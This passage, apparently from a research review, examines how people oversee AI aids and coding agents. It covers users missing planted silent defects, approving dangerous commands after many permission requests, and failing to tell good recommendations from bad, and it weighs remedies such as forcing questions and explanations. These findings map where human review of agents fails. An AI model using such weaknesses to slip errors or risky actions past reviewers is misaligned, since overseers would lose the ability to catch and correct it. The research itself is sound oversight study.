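In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what people do when they check an agent's work and still miss an error. They gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short Python tasks, which a coding agent completed for them. Two of each person's tasks contained no error, two contained an error that made an automatic test fail, and two contained a silent defect, meaning that the code was wrong but passed the test. The researchers had told participants that the test covered only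 basic functions. Participants judged finished code instead of a plan, but they also had to decide whether plausible work was correct.

They resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. After 79% of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their checking broke down at different points:

| What happened with the 43 unresolved defects | Number |
|---|---|
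| The participant relied on the automatic test alone | 6 |
| The participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested for a different problem | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the example or carefully testing cancelled charges would not. A participant had to work out which mistake the agent could have made before she could look for it, and asking the agent to "check" its code did not do this for her.

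Only six of the failures fit the simple form of automation bias, in which someone accepts the computer's output without looking further. Most people were reassured by checks that could not have found the defect. Whether they showed the weak form of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues describe depends on how accessible the evidence was. Everyone had access to the code, but it is debatable whether a beginner could readily see that it was missing refunds. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

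Participants' success rate rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their first-round results. In the second round, more of their checks addressed the requirements of the particular task, and they understood their checks' results better, though they did not check more often. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants resolved 75% of one kind of defect and 8% of another.

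### Approving a plan and approving an action

Outside experiments, many agents ask for permission before each command they run or file they change. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, but only 3% of its requests to take a single action.

People may look harder at a plan because it arrives once, before the work starts, while permission requests can interrupt them dozens of times a day. But rejection rates don't show how well people judge plans or requests. Most single actions are probably safe, so approving 97% of them could be about right. A user may also reject a good plan because reading it made her realise she wants something else. The gap between 39% for these plans and the roughly 13% of plans that He and colleagues' participants distrusted may reflect real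 stakes, different users or just the different question.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it replaced one permission request during a coding session with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the user approved it. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

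Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in human review looking bad. The testers knew they were in an evaluation and worked in a test environment, with none of their own files at risk. The fall from 17% to 5% may also be partly due to who was still in the experiment, since people who get through 50 requests in a session may be the ones who approve everything quickly. Even so, 17% is a low rate for a command meant to be obviously dangerous.

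Other evidence suggests that people tire of approving individual actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request did not give the user enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often people approve actions without trouble.

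In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a survey of software practitioners, 30.8% of respondents said they reviewed an agent's changes step by step. Some interviewees skipped the agent's explanations because there was too much to read. One felt that following them closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approving individual actions as already under strain and mentions reviewing whole plans beforehand as one alternative.

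A user who approves a plan still has to rely on the agent to follow it, and can find it hard to tell afterwards whether it did. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), two people independently read 100 runs of agents doing simulated household chores and judged whether each agent had kept to the structure of its plan. They agreed on 71, which is only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement (Cohen's kappa of 0.35). In one run, the agent opened a microwave three times while trying to heat a tomato. If two people studying the record can't agree whether this counts as following the plan, a user glancing at a list of actions will struggle to notice when the agent departs from it.

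### Do better agents make people worse at checking?

As agents improve, their users see fewer mistakes and may stop looking for them. Lyell and Coiera found that automation-bias errors are more common with consistently accurate automation, but their evidence comes from older kinds of software. The closest evidence about agents is an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between.

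This large difference remained after the researchers accounted for differences in task difficulty. But only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Visible failures brought no overall benefit, as participants resolved 39% of silent defects before seeing one and 40% afterwards.

People also describe checking agents less as they come to trust them. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees described checking an agent's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise tended to step back as their confidence in the agent grew. Stepping back is sensible if the agent is reliable enough to justify that confidence, so these accounts don't show that people check too little.

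None of these researchers gave comparable groups a weaker and a stronger agent and measured how many errors each group caught. The drop in Anthropic's experiment is a poor substitute for that comparison, because it followed a long series of requests and fatigue could have caused it even if the earlier requests had been unsafe. The claim that better agents make people worse at checking is therefore a reasonable conjecture with a little direct evidence.

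Further claims about scale are conjectures. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that agents can act faster than people can review, especially when many agents work together, and that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need. Zhou and colleagues expect that as errors become rare, checks will serve less to catch mistakes than to keep users from becoming complacent. Their experiment did not test this, and the simplified calculation above gives a reason to doubt it. Even on the most efficient schedule, a user of a very reliable agent would find nothing wrong in 99 of 100 checks, which is unlikely to keep the user alert.

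People can check an agent's work less carefully and still get better results if the agent makes fewer errors. Suppose an agent makes a hidden error in 20 tasks out of 100 and its user catches half of them, so ten get through. A better agent makes a hidden error in only two tasks out of 100. If the user catches just 9% of these, as in the 1 of 11 above, fewer than two get through, and if she stops checking altogether, two do. Someone who catches half the errors already misses the other half, so checking less can at most double the share she misses. Any agent that makes less than half as many errors will therefore leave her with fewer undetected ones.

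This advantage can disappear if people give better agents longer tasks. A ten-step plan in which each step is 99% reliable has a 9.6% chance of containing an error. A hundred-step plan in which each step is 99.9% reliable has almost the same chance, 9.5%, but the user has ten times as much to read. If she catches half the errors in short plans but only 9% in long ones, the share of plans with an undetected error rises from 4.8% to 8.7%. She still gets fewer errors per step, but one error may ruin a hundred steps instead of ten.

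The kind of error also matters. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants readily noticed mistakes that made a test fail, but a better agent can run the same test and fix those mistakes before anyone sees them. The remaining errors would then mostly be ones that don't make a test fail, which people would find harder to catch even if they checked as carefully as before. To find out whether reliability itself makes people careless, an experimenter would have to plant the same errors in the work of a more reliable and a less reliable agent, and vary only how often the rest of the work was right.

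## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table takes one example from each of the six cases. An empty cell means that the researchers did not measure that item.

| Who plans | What the aid proposes | When it appears | Good recommendations followed | Bad recommendations followed | Measured effect on plan quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots | A new route | At the start of the problem | 10 of 10 (6 of 10 chose the same side unaided) | 4 of 10 (1 of 10 chose the same route unaided) | Better on one flight, possibly worse on another |
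| Drone operators | Moving a deadline | Throughout the mission | | | Lowest score of four groups in the busy session, though only one gap was significant |
| Bail judges | A risk prediction | Before the decision | | | 2.4 points more misconduct than the algorithm at the same release rate |
| Car-parts merchants | Products to drop from a shop | Before the decision | | | Profitability 5.77% lower than with the software's choices |
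| Kenyan clinicians | Warnings about their notes | After they write the notes | At most 39% in full | 22% in full | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high, with no significant change in treatment failures |
| Users of an AI agent | A plan in numbered steps | Before the agent acts | 87% trusted | 87% trusted | |

The two percentages for clinicians come from different studies at the same clinics. In the trial, officers fully followed 195 alerts in total, so they fully followed at most about 39% of the 494 alerts that experts rated definitely safe and appropriate. In the earlier records, clinicians fully adopted 25 of 115 harmful recommendations (22%).

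The last column mixes two kinds of comparison. Researchers compared the pilots, drone operators and clinicians with people who had no such aid, but they compared the judges and merchants with the algorithm working alone. The same behaviour can look good on one comparison and bad on the other. In the first section's example, accepting 70% of recommendations regardless of quality produces a good plan 74% of the time, compared with 60% for the person alone and 80% for the aid alone. A study designed like the Kenyan trial would show a 14-point gain from the aid, while one designed like the merchants' trial would show a 6-point loss from overrides.

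People often could not tell good recommendations from bad ones in the cases where researchers could. The agent's users trusted both equally, and the Nigerian health workers chose among a model's suggestions only slightly better than chance. The pilots did better. All ten took the good route, and six refused the poor one.

The cases differ in the direction of the error, with agent users accepting too much of what the software recommended and the merchants and Zara's managers rejecting too much. The merchants and managers had their own ways of making these decisions before they got the software, whereas the agent's users started with a finished plan on the screen. That may explain the difference, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

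### Shorter searches and default choices

A recommendation may lead people to stop looking for alternatives too soon. On the Portland flight, only pilots who sketched their own routes explored more than one kind of route in detail. Experiments on when people see the advice suggest the same effect. Romeo and Conti describe one by Agudo and colleagues (2024), in which people judged a defendant's guilt with an AI system's help. Those who saw its assessment before forming their own were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues (2023) found a similar drawback among radiologists and cardiologists, although seeing the advice first also made their diagnoses more accurate.

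Some people search for alternatives and still accept a poor recommendation. On the San Antonio flight, nearly all the pilots with a recommended route also explored another kind of route. The Nigerian health workers had already written their own plans when the model commented, so its comments can't have stopped them from making a plan themselves.

On the San Antonio flight, pilots seem to have defaulted to the recommendation once they had rejected the western route. Layton and colleagues had think-aloud records that showed this, and few other studies have such records. The diversion from Hamburg may be similar, since a slightly wet runway put many pilots off Berlin. Defaulting after rejecting an alternative explains less when there are only two options, as when a merchant keeps or drops a product.

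People may default to something other than the aid's proposal. Zara's managers, for example, seem to have fallen back on their old pricing rule. People may settle for whichever complete plan takes the least further work, and for an experienced planner that may be her usual one.

### Saving effort

Accepting a recommendation usually takes less work than checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the most direct test of whether this difference in effort contributes to automation bias, an experiment in which 2,784 participants did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. Bengio and colleagues call people's preference for mental shortcuts a strong predictor of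 automation bias, and write that evidence of the bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025.

Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had 93 people use an AI dashboard to select job candidates. According to Romeo and Conti, those who examined the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. People who check thoroughly may also be better at judging candidates, so the checking may not fully explain their greater accuracy.

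Saving effort can be sensible. Suppose a check catches half of all bad recommendations, and the person replaces those with a good plan 60% of the time. If the aid is wrong 20% of the time, about one check in 17 turns a bad plan into a good one (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06). If it is wrong 2% of the time, only about one in 167 does. Someone who checks less as her aid improves may be right that the extra checks aren't worth the effort, unless a single bad plan would be disastrous.

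People trying to save effort do not always follow the aid. Managers of Zara's own shops overrode the software more often when they had more prices to set, perhaps because their old rule was easier to apply. Extra effort did not always help either. Many of the agent's users edited its plans and made the correct ones worse. In the study of silent defects in code, most of the failures came from people who had made extra checks that could not have found the problem.

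### Attention and its limits

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey made attention central to their explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency here means monitoring a system too little because it seems to be working. Researchers had usually treated it separately from automation bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both depend on where people direct their attention. Their model works as a loop:

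1. The system's reliability, the person's attitudes and her workload affect how inclined she is to rely on the system unchecked.
2. This inclination draws her attention away from the information she would need to check it. She may not look at that information, or may look without taking it in.
3. While the system is right, nothing goes wrong, and each success makes her more inclined to rely on it.
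4. When the system is wrong, she misses an event or follows a wrong directive. If she notices the failure, she becomes more watchful.

Skitka's students fit the model well because the joystick task drew their attention away from accurate gauges. The drone operators who let the computer destroy cancelled targets may fit too, if they had stopped watching the part of the job they thought the computer was handling.

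Checking a plan often takes more than looking at the right display. The pilots who took the poor route to San Antonio had displayed the radar picture, and the agent's users could see the whole plan. A person can read a plan closely and still not think of the question that would reveal its weakness.

Planners also get less of the feedback that makes people watchful again. A risky route succeeds if the gap between the storms stays open, and nobody sees how the rejected route would have gone. The model explains over-reliance better than under-reliance. It doesn't account for why merchants reject good recommendations, or why some strike planners refused to use a tool they knew could help.

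Romeo and Conti, drawing on Lyell and Coiera's review, note that automation bias also occurs when people have a single task and depends more on mental load than on multitasking. This makes the idea of limited attention more relevant to planning, although the load in planning comes from reasoning about the plan rather than from watching several displays.

### Fit with prior belief

The clearest evidence for selective adherence comes from the Dutch experiment with citizens, Green and Chen's experiments on risk scores, and the Zara managers' attachment to their old rule. The Dutch civil servants are the main counterexample.

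Romeo and Conti found that three of their 35 studies challenge automation bias as a distinct phenomenon and emphasise people's prior judgements instead. These are the Dutch teacher experiments, the study of police officers by Selten and colleagues, and a study by Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) in which 114 participants received AI recommendations on mental health cases. Romeo and Conti describe all three as evidence about experts, which doesn't fit the teacher experiments, where the citizens showed selective adherence and the civil servants did not.

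Critics' main objection to the three studies is that they can't account for people who follow wrong advice while saying they distrust it. Gaube and colleagues (2021), for example, found that radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI system, but relied on it anyway. The objection shows that prior attitudes aren't the whole explanation, but they could still be part of it, since a person can follow some bad advice that she dislikes and still be more willing to accept advice that suits her.

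Whether advice agrees with people's own answer strongly influences whether they follow it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with help from two AI systems. When one system agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take up correct advice from the other 64.5% of the time. This resembles selective adherence, but it could also be reasonable. If a team considered itself and both systems equally reliable, it would be right to prefer the answer that two of the three gave.

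AI advice can also change people's beliefs. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their opinions moved towards the views in its suggestions. Researchers who ask about people's beliefs only after showing them the advice could mistake this shift for selective adherence.

### Misjudged accuracy

People may use an aid badly because they overrate it or themselves. Agarwal and Moehring's fact-checkers relied too little on AI mainly because they overrated their own judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) had 9,000 people classify aircraft with AI advice. According to Romeo and Conti, people who knew very little about AI tended to avoid the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most came closest to the right balance. Some knowledge of AI may make people overconfident about when it works.

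People can also base their trust in an AI system on their experience with a different one, as Duan and colleagues (2024) found in an experiment with 45 people. People seldom assume that one colleague is reliable because another was.

However, people can rely too much on an aid without overestimating it. The students in Skitka's experiment underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong directives. Even a planner who knows that her aid is right 80% of the time and that she is right 60% of the time has good reason to accept every recommendation, which gives her a good plan 80% of the time. To reach the 92% in the first section's table, she would have to know which recommendations were bad.

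Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience and expertise in the subject protect people best against it. But experienced people are still affected. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists AI-generated scores for mammograms. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

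Romeo and Conti consider trust and task difficulty the main causes of automation bias. Yet in one study they cite, of 223 dermatologists, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance on the aid. Their review also can't show whether over-reliance is more common than under-reliance, because it included only studies that focused on automation bias or over-reliance.

### Shifting responsibility

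A planner may check less if she feels that the machine shares responsibility for the result. The bail studies give this some support, since judges seem to use recommendations partly to protect themselves from blame. But most participants in laboratory experiments face no blame for mistakes, and many still over-rely on the aid.

Making people feel more responsible has had little effect. Kupfer and colleagues found that emphasising responsibility did not significantly change how thoroughly people checked recommendations about job candidates, and Mosier and Skitka's attempt with pilots also failed. Romeo and Conti conclude that evidence for accountability as a remedy is lacking. Bengio and colleagues, however, write that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

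These conclusions are compatible if people respond to the kind of blame they expect. Someone told that she is responsible may decide that the responsible choice is to follow an approved aid. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary the penalty for accepting a bad recommendation separately from the penalty for overriding a good one. Without such a test, shifted responsibility is the least well supported of the proposed causes.

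### Do people and aids do better together?

Much of this research assumes that a person and an aid can do better together than either could alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the two alone, whether that was the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

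When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, it did slightly better (g = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Planning involves both kinds, as when a pilot draws possible routes and then picks one. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, so the analysis is a better guide to choosing between plans than to writing them.

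The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered more. When people were better alone, adding the AI produced a gain over both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better alone, adding people produced a loss (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks from one study, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI in each. Two of them show the contrast:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
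|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are better at deciding when to trust the AI. The formula from the first section fits this explanation if people and the AI make independent errors. Participants could have scored 69% on the hotel reviews by accepting about 78% of the advice regardless of quality. To score 90% on the birds, they had to accept good advice at least 4.5 times as often as bad advice.

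If that explanation is right, people who lose skill by relying on an aid will also become worse at correcting it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI was introduced. The study was a before-and-after comparison, so it can't rule out other reasons for the fall.

The average loss of −0.23 is a poor prediction for any particular aid, because results varied greatly between experiments. The standard is also slightly too strict, because the better of two imprecise measurements is often the one that happened to come out high. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

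*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers from later research on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the estimate of the loss uses a small part of the data. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

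Combinations of people and AI did better in this second analysis when each handled different parts of the work. Most aids in the six cases, like more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, instead propose something that the person accepts or overrides. The losses may therefore come partly from asking people to judge complete answers.

Many experiments also give people no chance to learn when an aid fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, found tentative evidence of better results in studies that told participants how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also received this feedback, and with losses when they did not. The studies differed in other ways, so the feedback may not have caused the gains.

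### How one planner makes both errors

Over-reliance and under-reliance happen on different recommendations, so the same person can do both. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines them for people who answer a question, receive advice and then answer again. Over-reliance is changing a correct answer after receiving wrong advice, and under-reliance is keeping a wrong answer after receiving correct advice. Over a hundred questions, one person can make each error many times.

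This will happen whenever she can't reliably tell good recommendations from bad ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats this skill as essential to relying on AI appropriately. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, separates the skill from a person's general willingness to accept advice.

Suppose a planner rates each recommendation and accepts those above some cut-off. Her ratings of good and bad recommendations each follow a bell curve with the same spread. If the averages are only half a standard deviation apart, she will rate many bad recommendations higher than many good ones.

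| How well she tells them apart | Her cut-off | Good recommendations rejected | Bad recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (averages 0.5 standard deviations apart) | Halfway between the averages | 40% | 40% |
| Poorly (0.5 apart) | Lower, so she is more trusting | 10% | 78% |
| Poorly (0.5 apart) | Higher, so she is more sceptical | 78% | 10% |
| Well (2 apart) | Halfway between the averages | 16% | 16% |

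Becoming more trusting or more sceptical exchanges one error for the other. Only telling the recommendations apart better reduces both.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that seems to have changed people's cut-off for following advice without helping them tell good advice from bad. The 240 participants judged used-car prices with an AI system that combined one assessment from photographs with another from the car's specifications, and some participants could see both assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Participants who saw the assessments agree followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, but seeing them disagree made no difference. Agreement between two sources is often good evidence elsewhere, so the participants'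 response was understandable even though it did not help them here.

Fixed habits such as naive advice weighting and selective adherence also produce both errors. Cabitza and colleagues saw both among doctors who made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Some stuck too firmly to their first judgement when the AI disagreed, and some came to trust the AI too much after it agreed with them.

Ability may affect which error a person makes more often. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, strong teams tended to take too little advice and weak teams too much, while middling teams had the best balance. If an organisation responded to a bad decision by telling everyone to be more sceptical, it might help its weaker planners, but it could lead its best ones to reject even more good advice.

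## What has been tried to help planners judge recommendations

A remedy for automation bias can stop people from accepting bad recommendations and still leave them with worse plans. The planner from the first section accepts 70% of recommendations regardless of quality. Her aid's plans are good 80% of the time, and her own 60%. A stern warning about the software might halve the number of recommendations she accepts, both good and bad, while a display that showed her which plans were risky might halve only the number of bad ones.

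| | Good recommendations accepted (a) | Bad recommendations accepted (b) | Chance of a good final plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 70% | 70% | 74% |
| More sceptical of everything | 35% | 35% | 67% |
| Better at spotting bad recommendations | 70% | 35% | 78% |

The warning also makes the planner reject good recommendations and fall back on her own weaker plans. An experimenter who measured only how often people followed wrong advice would miss this and rate the two remedies as equally good. In this example, a remedy that lowers both the rate of following good advice (a) and the rate of following wrong advice (b) improves plans only if it lowers b by more than 2.67 percentage points for every point it lowers a.

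General scepticism does help when the aid is poor. If the aid's plans were good only half the time, the warning would raise her chance of a good plan from 53% to 57%, but she would reach 60% by ignoring the aid. Getting better at telling good recommendations from bad ones helps with both aids.

### Asking people to think before they see the recommendation

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think about a decision before they can accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested such features with 199 people, recruited online, who received AI advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour. A simulated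 AI recommended replacements, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing something else.

Some participants saw the recommendation at once, with an explanation of how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar the flavours were. The forcing designs withheld the recommendation until participants had made their own choice, waited 30 seconds, or clicked a button, depending on the design. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The first row is calculated from the other two.

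| The AI's recommendation | No AI | Shown at once | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (three-quarters of the meals) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Wrong (a quarter of the meals) | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Participants followed 64% of the wrong recommendations when they saw them immediately and 48% when the program held them back. Holding recommendations back also seems to have lowered scores by about five points on the meals where the AI was right. Those meals were three times as common as the ones where it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, and overall scores did not differ significantly.

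The forcing designs reduced agreement with wrong recommendations by 16 points and with right ones by only about five, so they did more than make people sceptical of the AI in general. They would be more useful where the AI's mistakes are especially harmful. Even with forcing, though, participants did far worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

None of the three forcing designs did significantly better than the others, so asking people for their own answer had no clear advantage over making them wait. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. The people who trusted the AI most and most wanted to keep using it also tended to do worst on its mistakes, so an organisation that chose a design by user satisfaction could easily choose the wrong one. A 30-second wait would also have used a third of the time the strike planners had left after their orders changed.

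Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking. These people can enter a required answer without thinking hard about it.

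Having one's own plan isn't always enough either. The Nigerian health workers had their own plans before the model commented, and still chose poorly among its suggestions. *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) gives a possible reason. Because the person and the computer analyse the problem separately, the person becomes anchored to her own prediction and then has to work backwards from the computer's answer.

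*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises a different objection. Forcing designs still explain only the option the machine recommends, so a person who doubts it gets no help in assessing the others. This matters in planning because a pilot who rejects a poor route still has to find a better one. Pilots who sketched their own routes also had to think first, and some struggled to find a good one.

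### Offering options, criticism or questions

Layton and colleagues suggested showing pilots the best route on each side of a storm, but did not test this. Offering several options helps only if they don't all depend on the same mistake. In the meal experiment, the AI offered four replacements for each meal, but whenever it misread the photograph, all four were replacements for the wrong ingredient. Similarly, an eastern and a western route would give a pilot a real choice, but if the program treated the forecast as certain for both, she might still not ask how far the storms could drift.

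Another approach is to leave out the recommendation and supply evidence for and against each option. Holmberg and colleagues describe this as a way to keep the person in charge of the analysis, though their paper includes no experiment. In the nearest test among pilots, the diversion from Hamburg, half of those who saw highlighted problems but no recommendation still overlooked the traffic at Hanover.

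A computer can also wait for a person's plan and then criticise it, as the tools in the Nigerian and Kenyan clinics did. The Kenyan tool improved written plans, but clinical officers often failed to act fully on valid alerts, perhaps because someone who has already finished a plan sees an alert as extra work. This approach makes people come up with their own plan first, but they still have to judge whether each objection is right.

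A program can instead ask questions and leave the answers to the person. Holmberg and colleagues give the example of the Reflection Machine, a proposed tool that would ask doctors Socratic questions about their reasoning. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions about AI-written plans. Its 214 participants reviewed plans for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes, along with the draft each plan produced. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step in one, a missing essential step in another, and irrelevant steps in the third.

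Participants first judged whether the plan and draft were ready to use. One group then had to name the assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then judged the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted errors.

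People who answered the assumptions question accepted flawed plans significantly less often than people who answered the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively. But it did not do significantly better than clicking "Proceed", which is the comparison designers need when deciding whether to add a question at all. The statistical test treated each person's answers to different tasks as independent, which probably overstates the certainty of the result.

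A second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and tasks, contradicts the raw figures. People who answered the assumptions question were the most accurate group in the raw figures, but in the second analysis their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of people who answered no question (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The order of the other groups was also reversed, and flawed plans were easier to judge than sound ones instead of harder. The researchers may have coded right answers as wrong in this analysis. If so, the assumptions question worked well, but until this is confirmed or ruled out, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

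The questions did not measurably increase participants' reported workload. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, but those who answered it accepted the most flawed plans.

### Showing uncertainty and withholding advice

A confidence figure should make a recommendation easier to judge, provided the figure is usually lower for bad recommendations than for good ones. In the meal experiment, some participants who saw the recommendation immediately also saw how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain. They did no better than those who saw only the explanation.

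The accuracy ratings that helped doctors in the 2026 trial with ChatGPT came from other language models, so they could flag a mistake that ChatGPT had made with full confidence. This approach requires running the other models, and a doctor may trust a high rating too much when all the models share a mistake.

An aid can go further and withhold its most doubtful recommendations. Suppose 80 of its 100 recommendations are good, and it withholds 20, of which 10 are bad. A planner who accepts everything she sees gets 70 good plans from the remaining 80. If her own plans are good 60% of the time, she makes another 12 good plans for the withheld cases, for a total of 82 instead of 80, without having to judge any recommendations. The benefit depends on how well the aid identifies which of its recommendations are likely to be bad. If it withheld 20 at random, she would end up with only 76 good plans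 on average.

People may also respond differently to an adviser that sometimes gives no advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had participants make a series of personal finance decisions. They compared an AI that advised on every decision with one that advised on only some, which participants were told beforehand. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted more of the advice they received when the AI was selective, while those who did not tended to accept less.

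Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement. When the AI gave advice on every decision, self-described experts accepted less of it over time, and the selective AI slowed this decline. When the selective AI gave no advice, people who felt unsure of themselves had to make a decision they found hard without help.

The researchers chose at random when to withhold advice, so the experiment isolates people's reaction to the silence. But all the advice was sound, so the experiment can measure only a. An expert who becomes more receptive to good advice might become just as receptive to bad advice. The researchers report exploratory evidence that self-described experts accepted more advice where it would improve their decisions and became more accurate. A designer would have to weigh that benefit against less confident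 users' loss of advice they want.

### Explaining the recommendation

Showing people the reasons for a recommendation may not help them judge it better, though designers often assume it will. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which raised both a and b. People may assume a system is competent because it gives an explanation, without examining what the explanation says.

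A true explanation can also support a bad plan. The program that recommended the eastern route to San Antonio could have correctly explained that the route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation. This explanation would have made the route more convincing, even though it didn't mention that the storms might move.

Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI when they make its answers easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) studied people solving mazes with an AI's help. Across five studies with 731 participants, according to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze alone. In a large maze, for example, checking whether a highlighted path crosses a wall is quicker than finding the way out.

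A planner can check that a schedule meets every deadline much faster than she could write the schedule. But checking that no better schedule exists may take as long as planning from scratch, and an explanation of the recommended schedule helps her little with that. Explanations should therefore be more useful for spotting plans that break a stated rule than for spotting plans that are merely worse than an alternative.

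*AI Watchdog* also describes a data analysis design that split the work into smaller goals and assumptions. Users could edit these, and they became better at checking and correcting the results. But in He and colleagues' experiment, participants who could edit an agent's plans for everyday tasks made several good ones worse. Listing the assumptions may explain the difference, since people could see what to check, but the tasks and users also differed.

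In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make it easier to check the work of an agent that browses the web to answer questions. The agent normally shows a long list of its steps with screenshots. In an early study, people using this display missed small errors that made the final answer wrong. On a task about how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer.

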